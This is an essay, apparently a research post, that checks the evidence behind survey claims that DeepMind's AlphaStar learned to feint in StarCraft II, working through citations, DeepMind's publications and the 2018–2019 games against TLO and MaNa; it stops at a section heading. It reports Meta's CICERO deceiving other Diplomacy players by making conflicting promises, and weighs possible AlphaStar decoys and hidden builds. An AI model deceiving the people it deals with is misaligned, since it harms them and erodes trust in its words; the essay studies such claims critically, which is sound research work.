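Park and colleagues discuss StarCraft II in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which also appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They write that "AlphaStar's game data demonstrate that it has learned to effectively feint". The only source they cite for the feint is a news article. They cite the *Nature* paper in the same paragraph, but only for AlphaStar's existence and rating. They don't identify a game, moment or unit, though a reader will probably assume that somebody examined AlphaStar's games and found feints in them, because "game data" would normally mean replays or logs.

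### The news article behind the claim

The article is Kelsey Piper's *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (Vox, 2019). Its web address in Park and colleagues' reference list contains the date 24 January 2019. DeepMind announced AlphaStar that day, and MaNa beat the camera prototype live.

A blogger quoted three paragraphs of the article the next day. In them, Piper explains that StarCraft players have to make long-term choices with imperfect information, and reports that AlphaStar won all but one of its games. The quoted paragraphs don't mention feints. What the rest of the article says about feints, and what source it relies on, is unconfirmed.

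If Piper did describe a feint, the value of her description as evidence depends on who told her about it. MaNa or TLO could have told her where he had expected an attack, which would be good evidence that AlphaStar had misled him. A commentator watching both sides could have called a march a feint, but that would only be an interpretation. Someone at DeepMind could have passed on the result of an analysis, or just an impression. Piper or an expert could also have studied the replays, which DeepMind released with its announcement, but that is unlikely for a news report published the same day.

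The date also limits which games the article can describe. On 24 January, the public knew of eleven AlphaStar games, ten from the December series and one live exhibition game. DeepMind's staff could also have told a reporter about games the agents had played against each other in training. But the article can't describe AlphaStar's games on Battle.net, which didn't start until July, unless Vox revised it later.

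Park and colleagues did examine game data themselves for another program, CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy and which exchanges written messages with the other players. Meta had said that CICERO was largely honest, but Park and colleagues found deceptions in its game transcripts that Meta's paper had not reported. In Game 438141, CICERO, playing France, first agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and trick England. It then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England.

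The survey offers no comparable evidence for AlphaStar. Its acknowledgements thank a colleague for converting CICERO's game logs into a readable format, and its contributions statement credits one author with fact-finding experiments on CICERO. Neither mentions any work on AlphaStar's replays. The project began as a critique of Meta's claims about CICERO and later grew into a survey, so it makes sense that the evidence is much more detailed for CICERO than for the other examples. Surveys mostly have to rely on other people's findings, but "game data demonstrate" sounds like a finding from replays, and the citation leads instead to a newspaper-style report.

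CICERO was also easier to judge because it made its promises in words, which anyone can compare with what it did next, whereas AlphaStar sent no messages.

### What DeepMind wrote

The words "feint", "decoy", "bluff" and "deception" do not appear in DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, its October 2019 post or the *Nature* paper, including its methods section. These texts also contain no clear description of such a manoeuvre under another name.

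DeepMind's January post says that StarCraft players in general have to scout for hidden information and can develop abilities to "outwit the opponent". It also quotes MaNa, who said that playing AlphaStar had made him realise how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. No other player quoted in the post comes as close to discussing deception, but MaNa was describing his own play. His remark suggests that some of his usual tricks didn't work on AlphaStar, not that AlphaStar used tricks itself.

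DeepMind also published a visualisation of AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. It shows what the agent observed, the activity inside its network, some of the actions it was considering, such as where to click and what to build, and its prediction of who would win. DeepMind presented the visualisation as an illustration of how the agent worked and did not claim that it revealed a feint. A display like this might show some sign that the agent was considering an attack in one place while its troops threatened another, but it wouldn't show why the agent was considering those actions.

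The October post quotes TLO as saying that AlphaStar "knows exactly when to engage or disengage with its opponent". An agent that is good at disengaging will abandon some attacks, and a viewer could mistake these for feints.

The same DeepMind post quotes another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and its strategies entirely its own. An unusual strategy can catch an opponent unprepared even if AlphaStar isn't trying to mislead or hide anything. Neither his statement nor TLO's includes an example of a manoeuvre.

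In *Nature*, Vinyals and colleagues focus on how they trained AlphaStar and how strong it became. They report its ratings, win rates, action speed and delays, and the mix of units it built. They also removed or changed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. None of these measurements tracks where an army went, whether the opponent saw it or how the opponent responded, so they could not reveal a feint. The paper uses "exploits" and "blind spots" to refer to strategies that some league agents could not beat, whether or not those strategies involved deception.

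The paper's supplementary files include replays of the online games, which are the natural place to look for feints. Vinyals and colleagues count 360 online games across the three versions they tested, which would be enough to check whether an agent repeated a manoeuvre. However, DeepMind released the replays about nine months after Piper's article, and Park and colleagues cite no analysis of them.

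DeepMind's staff also talked about AlphaStar less formally. Brown wrote in *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players*, a PC Gamer article, that DeepMind, MaNa and TLO would take questions on Reddit later that day. One of them could have described a feint there or in an interview. Such a remark would be useful, especially from MaNa or TLO, but Park and colleagues don't cite one.

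DeepMind's silence about feints is only weak evidence that AlphaStar never feinted. Feints are so common in StarCraft that the researchers may not have thought one worth mentioning in a paper about training methods. But the January post was meant to impress the public, and in it DeepMind described strategies it found interesting. If its researchers had noticed that an agent had learned to trick its opponents, they would have had a good reason to mention it there.

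### Photon Cannons, Dark Templar and two Oracles

DeepMind came closest to reporting hidden builds or decoys in its January post, which described how the agents' strategies changed during training. Early in the league, according to DeepMind, agents favoured "cheesy" strategies such as very quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templar. As training went on, they dropped these for others, such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy, or sacrificing two Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers.

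StarCraft players call a strategy "cheese" if it is a gamble that wins quickly against an unprepared opponent but tends to leave the player behind if it fails. In a Cannon rush, a Protoss player builds several Photon Cannons, which are defensive buildings that shoot at enemies, in or next to the opponent's base to destroy it. This works best if the opponent doesn't notice the first buildings until it is too late to stop them. A Dark Templar rush also relies on surprise.

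Both are therefore plausible settings for a hidden build, but the passage doesn't show one. DeepMind doesn't mention where the agents put their buildings, whether they killed scouts or what their opponents had seen. A rush can also win because of its speed. If the opponent is slow to train soldiers or hasn't learned how to respond, a Cannon rush can succeed in plain view, and a Dark Templar can win even if the opponent saw the Shrine. This is a real possibility here, because the opponents were other agents early in league training, not professionals.

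DeepMind calls the rushes risky and says that the league moved away from them. It doesn't say that the agents learned to anticipate surprise attacks, and the league would also have changed strategy if the agents had simply got better at defending against attacks they could see. The passage also covers only how early agents played each other, so it isn't evidence that the stronger agents that later faced TLO and MaNa were hiding anything.

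Vinyals and colleagues mention Cannon rushes too, but as something AlphaStar had to face. To test how robust the league was, they trained opponents to follow 17 chosen strategies, including a Cannon rush and early flying units. We can't tell from the main agents' wins in this test whether they misled anyone.

The Oracle attack may have been ordinary harassment. DeepMind gives its purpose as disrupting the opponent's workers and economy, and an Oracle can kill workers very quickly. "Sacrificing" two Oracles suggests giving them up for something more valuable, but that could be the damage they did. To count as decoys, they would have had to distract the opponent from something more important, and DeepMind describes no second attack.

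### How the wording changed

Park and colleagues describe the feint differently in their executive summary and main text, and a later survey by a different team describes it a third way. The table compares the three descriptions.

| Where the claim appears | What AlphaStar supposedly did | Source cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, executive summary | Pretended to move its troops one way while "secretly planning an alternative attack" | Piper |
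| Park and colleagues, main text | Sent forces somewhere as a distraction, without intending to attack there | Piper |
| A survey led from Peking University, November 2025 | Manipulated the fog of war "to show false troop positions" while hiding its real attack | Two 2019 works by Vinyals and others |

According to the executive summary, AlphaStar only pretends to move its troops, but a player can't do this in StarCraft without actually moving them. The main text is more accurate because it describes AlphaStar sending real forces somewhere. However, it leaves out the other attack, and a distraction that the player doesn't use for anything is a poor example of a feint.

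Both versions also include a claim about what was going on inside AlphaStar, either that it had a secret plan or that it had no intention. DeepMind wrote in January that the network predicted "the expected sequence of actions for the rest of the game", which could be read as evidence of a plan. The *Nature* paper describes something more limited in the later network, which at each step produced probabilities for its current action (what to do, with which units, where, and when to look at the game again). Vinyals and colleagues call their approach "model-free", which means that the agent, unlike a chess program, did not work out possible future positions before it acted. Such an agent can still behave as though it has a plan, but nobody published an observation of a secret plan to attack elsewhere.

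The wording changed more in a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025). *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* says that AlphaStar was "manipulating the fog-of-war system", but the rules of StarCraft II don't let a player change what the fog shows the opponent. AlphaStar could affect which of its units the opponent saw by choosing where to move them, but the opponent saw those units in their real positions.

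The closest thing to a false troop position in StarCraft II is a Sentry's hallucination, but hallucinations have nothing to do with the fog of war, and Chen and colleagues don't mention them. Their sentence makes more sense as a loose way of saying that AlphaStar showed some of its troops to give a false impression of its plans. That would be an ordinary feint, so the claim would need the same evidence as the one by Park and colleagues.

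Chen and colleagues also replaced the citation to Piper with two 2019 works whose first author is Vinyals. These are probably DeepMind's January post, which the *Nature* paper lists under Vinyals's name, and the *Nature* paper itself. If so, neither supports the claim. The new citation looks stronger than the old one because it appears to lead to the people who built AlphaStar, and a reader who trusts it may conclude that DeepMind reported the feints.

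Chen and colleagues cite the survey by Park and colleagues elsewhere, so they may have taken the example from there and cited what looked like the original source instead of the news article. Errors commonly enter surveys this way, but their text doesn't establish that it happened here.

AlphaStar is Chen and colleagues' only example of a feint by an AI system, so this part of their classification depends on it. The example doesn't meet their own formal definition, under which a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. In StarCraft, the signal might be a group of Stalkers walking towards a base, and the action might be the opponent's decision to bring his army there. Applying the definition would require at least a particular game in which the opponent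 responded this way and AlphaStar gained from it, but they don't identify one.

They also say that their definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. But when they describe feints, they refer to systems that "deliberately display false intentions" and need a deep understanding of the opponent's psychology. A replay could not show that AlphaStar understood its opponent's psychology.

AlphaStar is even harder to classify under other definitions of deception. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs, and distinguishes this from cases in which unexpected behaviour merely surprises people. By that definition, a professional's surprise at one of AlphaStar's attacks would not show deception. A researcher would first have to decide what a mismatch means for a program whose outputs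 are commands to units, not statements that can be true or false, and then look for one inside the network.

### Did feints help AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players?

Park and colleagues then write that "such advanced deceptive capabilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players". This combines evidence about two different programs. AlphaStar Final achieved the 99.8% result, playing online in summer 2019. An article from 24 January can only have described the December agents, the camera prototype or agents from their training.

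DeepMind wrote in October that AlphaStar Final's league had started only with agents trained on human replays, not with agents from its past experiments. AlphaStar Final therefore didn't inherit any trick that the December agents had discovered in their own league. It may have learned similar tricks because it was trained in a similar way, but that is a guess, and it also played under stricter limits and against more kinds of opponent.

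"Defeat" is also the wrong word for the result, because AlphaStar Final played only 90 games. The 99.8% is the share of ranked players whose ratings were lower than AlphaStar's. Vinyals and colleagues calculated its ratings with Blizzard's model, in which the chance that AlphaStar beats a given opponent is approximately

P(win) = Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568).

Here r is AlphaStar's rating, rᵢ is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in ratings into a probability of winning. A player rated 100 points above the opponent should win about 57% of the time. For each race, the researchers looked for the value of r that made AlphaStar's actual wins and losses most likely.

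The rating calculation uses only the results and the opponents' ratings. Two agents that won the same games, one by feinting and the other by controlling its Stalkers better, would get the same rating. A high rating therefore can't show that feints helped, even if AlphaStar did feint. To find out, researchers would have to compare its results with and without feints. The experiments in the *Nature* paper made this kind of comparison for the camera, the action limit, the use of human replays and the make-up of the league, but not for any tactic.

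### Why the surveys could still be right

None of this shows that AlphaStar didn't feint. It began by imitating strong human players, who feint as an ordinary part of the game, and then practised winning against opponents with limited information. It would be a little surprising if it had reached Grandmaster without ever feinting.

Park and colleagues make a similar argument about competitive games in general. They write that it is "not so surprising" when AI systems become deceptive in environments that select for deception, and name StarCraft II, Diplomacy and poker. Their broader conclusion that AI systems have learned to deceive doesn't depend on AlphaStar, since CICERO's messages are much better evidence for it.

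*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about feints in a simpler game. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players spread their armies over a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general, while fog hides most of the map. The paper says that deception "emerges naturally" in this game. A player can feint towards one side to cover a real attack on the other, or take an army around the opponent through the fog and strike an undefended general from behind. This supports the view that fog encourages feints, but only as an argument about what good players can be expected to learn. The passage is about why the game is complex and doesn't report what the trained agent did.

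*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), which describes an earlier Generals.io agent, lists "Feints and Sidesteps" among the behaviours that the agent learned by playing against itself. According to the paper, when two armies approach each other or one chases the other, it often helps to step aside or move unexpectedly to confuse the opponent. The paper reports that the agent did this in ways that even the top players had not shown, and refers to four replays.

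Their evidence is also limited. Stepping aside during a chase may just be a dodge, rather than a threat in one place that covers an attack in another. The developers also picked the replays as examples, so the replays don't show how often the agent made such moves or whether they helped it win. But the developers do say what kind of situation the behaviour occurred in and identify games where anyone can look for it. Park and colleagues do neither for AlphaStar, although the replays of the December series had been public for more than four years when they wrote their survey.

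## What happened in the ten games of December 2018, and how did players read them?

AlphaStar beat TLO five times on 12 December 2018 and MaNa five times a week later. DeepMind kept both results secret until its broadcast on 24 January, when it showed some of the games and released replays of all ten. Anyone who saw AlphaStar feint against a person before Piper's article came out almost certainly saw it in one of these games or in the live exhibition game that ended the broadcast.

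Two experienced StarCraft II commentators, Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski and Kevin "RotterdaM" van der Kooi, presented the games. In the remarks the press quoted, they and the players TLO and MaNa talk about AlphaStar's control of its units and its odd choices, and none of them calls any of its moves a feint or a decoy. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, recommends two longer accounts, a video analysis by Artosis and a recording of MaNa discussing the match on his livestream. Whether Artosis or MaNa describes a feint in them is unconfirmed.

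The comments that come closest to describing AlphaStar's play as deceptive are from the online question session that DeepMind's researchers held with TLO and MaNa after the broadcast. Amateur players who had studied the replays made some of them, and Vinyals made one.

### Five games against TLO

The pseudonymous writer gwern kept a short list of the games during the broadcast. In the first, AlphaStar survived TLO's attacks on its workers and won quickly with an attack from a single base. It won the second with Carriers, which are large warships that take a lot of resources to build, and the third with many Disruptors. The list gives only the results of the last two games.

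Any of these three armies could have surprised TLO, but the list doesn't show whether any of them was a hidden build. That depends on when TLO first saw the relevant buildings and whether AlphaStar did anything to keep his scouts away.

TLO blamed much of the result on his own play. He told Artosis that he had made many mistakes because he was not a Protoss player, according to Synced (2019), a technology news site. He had prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and judged his level below professional standard. In the question session he said that most of his practice opponents had used fairly standard builds, so AlphaStar's style was new to him and his inexperience showed.

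He also told DeepMind that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head". By his account, AlphaStar surprised him, a professional, with how it used strategies he already knew. He doesn't mention it concealing anything.

A training bonus may partly explain the Disruptors. DeepMind gave some agents an extra incentive to build a particular unit, so that the league would contain a variety of armies. In the question session, Vinyals described an agent that earned 1 for a win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor. For that agent, a build with a Disruptor that won 60% of its games earned more on average (0.6 × 2 = 1.2) than a build without one that won 90% (0.9 × 1 = 0.9). If TLO met this agent in the third game, the bonus would help explain why it built Disruptors, but not why it built so many, since one was enough to earn the bonus.

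The TLO games are also weak evidence about the agents MaNa played a week later. Those agents beat the earlier ones 94% of the time during training, by Korzekwa's count from DeepMind's chart.

### The attack that MaNa expected

In the question session, MaNa described a false belief he had held during the games. Early on, he saw many Gateways and hardly any advanced buildings, and feared he would lose within the next minute. Human players who attack like this usually commit fully, so he defended too heavily and neglected his economy. He said he had not realised during those five games that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy that would let it continue if the attack failed.

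This is moderately strong evidence. MaNa saw the Gateways, prepared for a bigger gamble than the one AlphaStar was making, and thought the preparation had hurt him. We know this from his own account, which is usually the hardest kind of evidence to get.

But AlphaStar hadn't shown him anything false. It built Gateways, used them to make soldiers and attacked with the soldiers. MaNa drew the wrong conclusion from true information because he applied a rule that works against people. Whaley's definition would exclude this as a mistake that MaNa brought on himself. The broader definition that Park and colleagues use would require evidence that AlphaStar built so many Gateways because opponents overreacted to them. Nothing in MaNa's account suggests that, and an agent that simply favored basic units would have frightened him just as much.

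AlphaStar's reluctance to commit also explains some movements that could pass for feints. One viewer admired how it ran into MaNa's army, killed one valuable unit and backed off. Another described a game in which its Phoenixes repeatedly lifted a Stalker out of MaNa's advancing army and dropped it when the rest of the army came up, wasting a lot of energy.

AlphaStar's repeated threats against MaNa look like raids or attacks that it abandoned. Someone looking for deception might think they were meant to hold his attention, but neither viewer described a second attack that benefited from them. The viewer who reported the Phoenixes thought AlphaStar had blundered, and wondered whether it forgot about the army as soon as the army went out of sight.

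### The fifth game against MaNa

The best candidates for deception are in MaNa's fifth game, which the broadcast left out. In his list, gwern notes only that someone had described it as "especially bizarre". One viewer, a self-described mediocre player, watched the replay several times and then asked DeepMind why the commentators hadn't covered it.

According to the viewer, AlphaStar tried more than once to put a gas building on one of MaNa's geysers, which would have denied MaNa the gas. It also placed a single Pylon close to MaNa, who sent both of his Stalkers to destroy it. Meanwhile it was preparing an attack from forward buildings, including a Robotics Facility and a Stargate that was surprisingly close to MaNa. Shield Batteries, which recharge the shields of nearby units, supported its first soldiers. It had put its first Gateway and the building that unlocks Stalkers on low ground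 outside its main base. He said it had built them on the high ground in every other game.

Between them, he and one other viewer saw three possible deceptions in this: the Pylon as a distraction, the buildings on low ground as a false sign that AlphaStar was about to open a second base, and the forward buildings as a hidden build.

The replay can't show whether the Pylon was a decoy, a serious attempt to get a foothold that happened to delay MaNa when it failed, or both, because AlphaStar could benefit either way. MaNa used two Stalkers to destroy it, and the viewer thought this gave AlphaStar time to set up its attack. But MaNa was right to destroy it, since AlphaStar could have used a Pylon there to power Photon Cannons or bring in soldiers. The viewer estimated that 99% of professionals would have attacked it.

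The argument about the low ground is weaker. It depends on AlphaStar having built elsewhere in its other games, but other agents played those games. The comparison therefore shows that this agent had a different habit from the rest, not that it departed from its own habit to mislead MaNa. The viewer himself wasn't sure how an opponent would read the position, and thought it could also have looked like an invitation to attack early.

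The forward buildings are the most convincing of the three. Proxy buildings stand far from where an opponent would normally look, which is one sign that a build is hidden rather than merely unseen. The viewer also believed the attack surprised MaNa, although MaNa had scouted AlphaStar's base thoroughly and could have guessed from the missing buildings that they were somewhere else.

However, AlphaStar had another reason to build there. Immortals are slow, and a Robotics Facility near the enemy saves them the walk across the map. The viewer didn't say when MaNa first saw each building, but the public replay would show this. A building that MaNa saw before AlphaStar used it would not reach the second rung of the ladder, however oddly placed it was. If he saw none of them, the game would be good evidence that the build had the effect of a hidden one on MaNa, but only in one game by one agent.

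The viewer acknowledged that nobody could ask AlphaStar what it had meant to do and that the whole sequence might have been random noise. The other viewer was less careful and called the Pylon a clear attempt to distract MaNa.

### Buildings cancelled after a scout had seen them

Somebody also asked DeepMind whether its agents had shown signs of deceiving their opponents, such as by hiding buildings, cancelling something after a scout had seen it, faking an attack, or copying one build and then switching to another.

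Vinyals replied that DeepMind had seen agents start buildings and cancel them when scouted. He said that this happened sometimes and that it would be hard to know why. He didn't address the other examples, including the false attack, the only one that matches the claim Park and colleagues later made.

This comes from the project's leader and goes further than what DeepMind said in its announcement or in *Nature*. It is still ambiguous, because the cancelled Stargate could be either a decoy or a spoiled surprise. Players get back most of the resources spent on an unfinished building when they cancel it, so AlphaStar would have lost little either way.

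If the agents really did cancel buildings because of the scout, the simpler explanation is that they had learned to rely on surprise for some buildings and to give them up once the opponent had seen them. That would be better evidence of hidden builds than of decoys, and unusually good evidence, because the agents would have been reacting to whether the opponent could see the buildings.

But Vinyals gave no numbers. Agents may also have cancelled buildings when no scout was near, as human players do when they change their minds, and people would be more likely to notice the cases with a scout. He also didn't name a game, so he may have been talking about training games between agents rather than the ten games against TLO and MaNa.

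### Dark Templar from the human side

In one game, MaNa made the best-documented attempt to surprise an opponent with concealed technology by building Dark Templar, which are cloaked soldiers. Irpan writes that AlphaStar started building Observers to reveal them as soon as they came within its sight. Irpan thought a human could not have reacted so quickly.

Human players have to spot the faint shimmer of a cloaked unit on their screen while doing everything else. Vinyals said DeepMind at first gave the agents no information about the shimmer, but later added a signal that marked any position with a cloaked unit. The December agents had no camera to move, so they could receive that signal from anywhere within their units' sight.

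AlphaStar apparently hadn't prepared for MaNa's Dark Templar, so the fog of war had kept them hidden until they arrived. The surprise then ended at once, and their cloaking helped MaNa much less than it would have against a person. There is no comparable account of AlphaStar using Dark Templar against TLO or MaNa.

TLO described a related weakness in the question session. He said the agents often pulled back much of their army to deal with a small raid, and that AlphaStar was easier to distract than he had expected.

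### Stalkers on three sides

Commentators and players talked most about MaNa's fourth game. It looked in some ways like a feint, because AlphaStar divided its army and threatened MaNa from several directions. Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft' Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* gives the fullest account.

AlphaStar built a huge army of Stalkers with Blink, the teleport upgrade. MaNa answered with the textbook response to Stalkers, a more advanced army that included about eight Immortals. He held off AlphaStar's first attack and then moved out across the map to counterattack.

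AlphaStar met him in the open. It split the Stalkers into groups and came at his army from the upper left, the upper right and the south. Each group moved in, fired and moved out of the Immortals' range. When a Stalker was badly damaged, AlphaStar teleported it away and kept the others shooting.

A damaged Stalker does as much damage as a healthy one, so a Stalker army loses firepower only when a Stalker dies. AlphaStar rescued individual Stalkers just before they died, so MaNa's damage was spread over many units and killed few of them, while AlphaStar kept killing his Immortals. A professional can do this with one group, but AlphaStar did it with three at once, too far apart for a human to see on one screen. MaNa lost the game because he lost all his Immortals.

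According to Vice, MaNa protested that no human opponent would have controlled the Stalkers so well. RotterdaM, a strong Protoss player, had said that the first game against MaNa left him unconvinced, but he now called this kind of control technically impossible and said, "What we saw there, that's not human." Both men were describing how well AlphaStar controlled its units, and neither suggested that MaNa had misunderstood where the attack was coming from.

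The Stalkers' attack was real on all three sides. In a feint, one force threatens and holds back while another takes advantage of the defenders' absence. Here, every group was doing damage, and none was covering for a more important action elsewhere. MaNa could see the Stalkers and correctly believed that they threatened him from three directions. He would probably have lost the fight in the same way even if he could have seen the whole map.

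The groups mainly gave MaNa more to do than a person can manage. Arguably, each also acted as bait for the others. If the Immortals turned towards the Stalkers in the south, those Stalkers could retreat while the two northern groups kept firing. This would have worked because the southern group would have gone on killing MaNa's units if he had ignored it. At most, the groups took turns drawing his fire, which is closer to what the Army manual calls a diversion.

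### Out-thinking or "out-surprising"?

MaNa told DeepMind that he had seen "different strategies across almost every game". Much of this variety came from DeepMind's decision to use a new agent for every game, so it is weaker evidence of versatility than it would be from a single human opponent.

In The Escapist's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the game developer Shamus Young called this one of AlphaStar's biggest advantages. He pointed out that matches have several games partly so that each side can look for weaknesses in the other. TLO and MaNa never got to use the weaknesses they found.

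The change of agent may have made AlphaStar harder to predict, but it didn't deceive the players in the sense of giving them a false idea of what was coming. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random is also unpredictable without misleading the opponent. In the December series, the choice of agent was made outside the game, so no agent decided to abandon the strategy that the last one had used. The players' surprise at a new style therefore can't show that any agent had learned to mislead.

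Some of the agents may also have been less flexible than they looked in the series. After watching all ten replays, TLO and MaNa thought the agents' choice of units was still a weakness. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, disagreed that the agents were rigid. He said many of them changed their armies considerably in response to what they saw, and that together they had countered ten different strategies from professionals.

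Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quoted a similar doubt from the AI researcher Vanessa Volz. She said the professionals found some of AlphaStar's strategies hard to answer because they were unfamiliar, such as its overproduction of Stalkers and workers. This made it unclear to her whether this part of its play was "out-thinking or rather out-surprising the human player".

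Her examples, the extra workers and the Stalkers, are useful because AlphaStar hid neither. Professionals usually stop adding workers to a base before the extra ones bring in much less than the first. AlphaStar kept adding them, which delayed its second base but, as Irpan notes, left it with workers to spare when an opponent raided them. Anyone who scouted the base could count the workers, and MaNa could easily see the Stalkers.

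A hidden build can leave an opponent unprepared, but one glimpse of a hidden Dark Shrine is enough to warn a professional, because every professional knows what it means. An unfamiliar build can leave a player unprepared even if he sees all of it, because he may still not know how dangerous it is. MaNa misjudged the Gateways for this second reason, so seeing the whole map might not have helped him.

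TLO defended MaNa along these lines on the day of the broadcast, in a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2019). He told people who thought MaNa had played badly that AlphaStar was very hard to face because it "plays completely different than a human" and MaNa had no experience of it. MaNa said in the question session that AlphaStar's biggest advantage had been his lack of information about it. Practice would reduce that advantage, whereas a good feint can work even on someone who knows that feints are possible.

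### Speed or strategy?

Most critics attributed the ten wins to AlphaStar being faster and more precise than a human can be. If they are right, deception explains little of its success.

DeepMind had limited the agents' speed but still allowed short bursts. Irpan reports caps of 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a full minute. The five-second cap allowed 50 actions, and an agent could bunch many of them into the second or two that decided a fight. The cap for the 2019 online games was 22 actions in five seconds.

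Viewers saw the game's counter reach 900 and even 1,500 actions a minute. Vinyals explained that the counter gave extra weight to some actions, so these figures didn't show that the agents had broken the cap. But his explanation didn't address the complaint that the cap itself was too generous. Agents also never misclick, while people become less accurate as they speed up.

On 29 January, DeepMind corrected its chart of action rates, so TLO's inflated average no longer served as evidence that AlphaStar had been slow. DeepMind also conceded the critics' point about bursts. But it did not change its conclusion that AlphaStar had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making", not through faster clicking, faster reactions or its wider view.

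Korzekwa tested this with the replays of the five MaNa games. In the second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa's peak rate over five seconds was also higher, at 615 actions a minute to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached that peak early on by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, which achieved almost nothing.

AlphaStar peaked in the fight that probably won it the game. Within seconds, it moved its army into MaNa's base, concentrated fire on his most vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground and attacked his workers, while still giving orders in its own base.

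Korzekwa then compared all five games with 15 replays of matches between professionals. The professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he doubted that any of them exceeded 450 with useful combat commands alone. One won with a peak of only 215. AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or more in combat in each of its wins against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that speed probably decided the games, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. He had judged by eye which actions belonged to a fight, he was not an expert on the game, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds.

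MaNa reached the same conclusion. Asked whether decisions or mechanics had won the games, he said that it was mechanics and that there hadn't been many crucial decisions. Whenever the two armies were about the same size, he said, AlphaStar had won the fight. Young described a battle that AlphaStar won even though it attacked uphill through a narrow passage with fewer and worse units.

DeepMind's best argument was that its camera prototype had become almost as strong as the version with the wider view. This is relevant to the view, but hardly to speed, because both versions got their ratings by playing other agents, which could also act in bursts and never misclicked. Since every agent in the league shared these advantages, the ratings couldn't measure how much they helped against a human.

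The failure of earlier programs better supports DeepMind's view. Irpan points out that StarCraft bots had been issuing thousands of actions a minute for years without coming close to professional level. He thought AlphaStar's control was impressive partly because it made so many good decisions about when to advance and retreat. So speed alone wasn't enough to beat MaNa, but AlphaStar may still have needed it. Nobody tested the December agents against a professional under a stricter cap on actions.

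AlphaStar most likely won because it made good enough decisions to reach even fights and then controlled its units better than any human could. This makes the fourth rung of the ladder almost impossible to reach in these games. Even if the Pylon in the fifth game did distract MaNa, we can't tell how much that helped AlphaStar, because it was so likely to win the fights anyway.

### The episodes compared

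The third column gives the highest rung of the ladder that the public accounts support.

| Episode | Who read it, and how | Highest rung | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-base attack, Carriers and Disruptors against TLO | TLO: familiar strategies used in ways he hadn't thought of | Movement | Unfamiliar play; no sign that AlphaStar hid it |
| Many Gateways, few advanced buildings against MaNa | MaNa: he expected an all-out attack and defended too much | Response | MaNa misread a real threat; no feint shown |
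| Brief attacks and Phoenix lifts that AlphaStar broke off | Viewers: bold raids, or a lapse of memory | Sight | Raids or abandoned attacks; no second action reported |
| Stalkers on three sides, MaNa's fourth game | RotterdaM and MaNa: inhuman control | Sight | A real attack on several fronts, not a feint |
| Pylon near MaNa, fifth game | Viewers: a distraction | Response | Possible decoy, but also useful as a foothold |
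| First buildings on low ground, fifth game | One viewer: a false sign of a second base | Movement | Weak; the comparison is with other agents |
| Forward buildings, fifth game | Viewers: a surprise attack | Movement; Sight if the replay confirms it | Best candidate for a hidden build |
| Buildings cancelled when scouted, game unknown | Vinyals: it happened, for reasons hard to know | Sight | Undecided; fits a spoiled surprise better than a decoy |
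| Dark Templar, made by MaNa | Irpan: AlphaStar reacted faster than a human could | Sight | A human's surprise, which AlphaStar quickly answered |

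## What do AlphaStar's defeats and its online games add?

AlphaStar controlled its units so well in its December 2018 games that it is hard to tell whether anything else decided them. Its defeats are easier to interpret. In the first, a live exhibition game on 24 January 2019, MaNa kept pulling AlphaStar's army out of position with a small threat.

### The live game

Brown reported that MaNa's opponent, the camera prototype, made the stronger start. It raided MaNa's workers with Oracles. One viewer noted that it had three bases to MaNa's two, and thought a professional taking over its position at eight minutes would have won easily. MaNa had copied the December agents' habit of building extra workers, which he later said had worked out well.

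AlphaStar then set off for MaNa's base with a large army, mostly Stalkers. MaNa responded by flying a Warp Prism carrying Immortals into AlphaStar's base. The fullest account of what followed is Shamus Young's column in The Escapist, *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*. Young thought that AlphaStar could have ignored this small force, accepted some damage and gone on to crush MaNa. Instead it marched its whole army home, and MaNa flew his units away when the army arrived. Each time the army set out again, MaNa came back and the army turned round, until MaNa had built an army large enough to win.

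AlphaStar could have countered the attack by leaving a few Stalkers at home or building some defences. It could also have made a Phoenix to chase the Warp Prism, since it already had the necessary Stargate, but viewers noticed that it kept making Oracles.

The commentators saw the pattern during the game. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) quotes Artosis as saying that MaNa could gain an advantage if he could "continue to lure AlphaStar back". Artosis also noticed that one of MaNa's cloaked Observers was following AlphaStar's army, and said that AlphaStar "either doesn't know or doesn't care".

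MaNa finally attacked with an army built around Immortals. He had researched upgrades and AlphaStar had none. Immortals had failed him in the fourth December game against a mass of Stalkers with Blink, but one viewer pointed out that AlphaStar didn't have that army this time. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on Team Liquid's website, credited MaNa's win to careful scouting and the Immortals.

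### Was MaNa's trick a feint?

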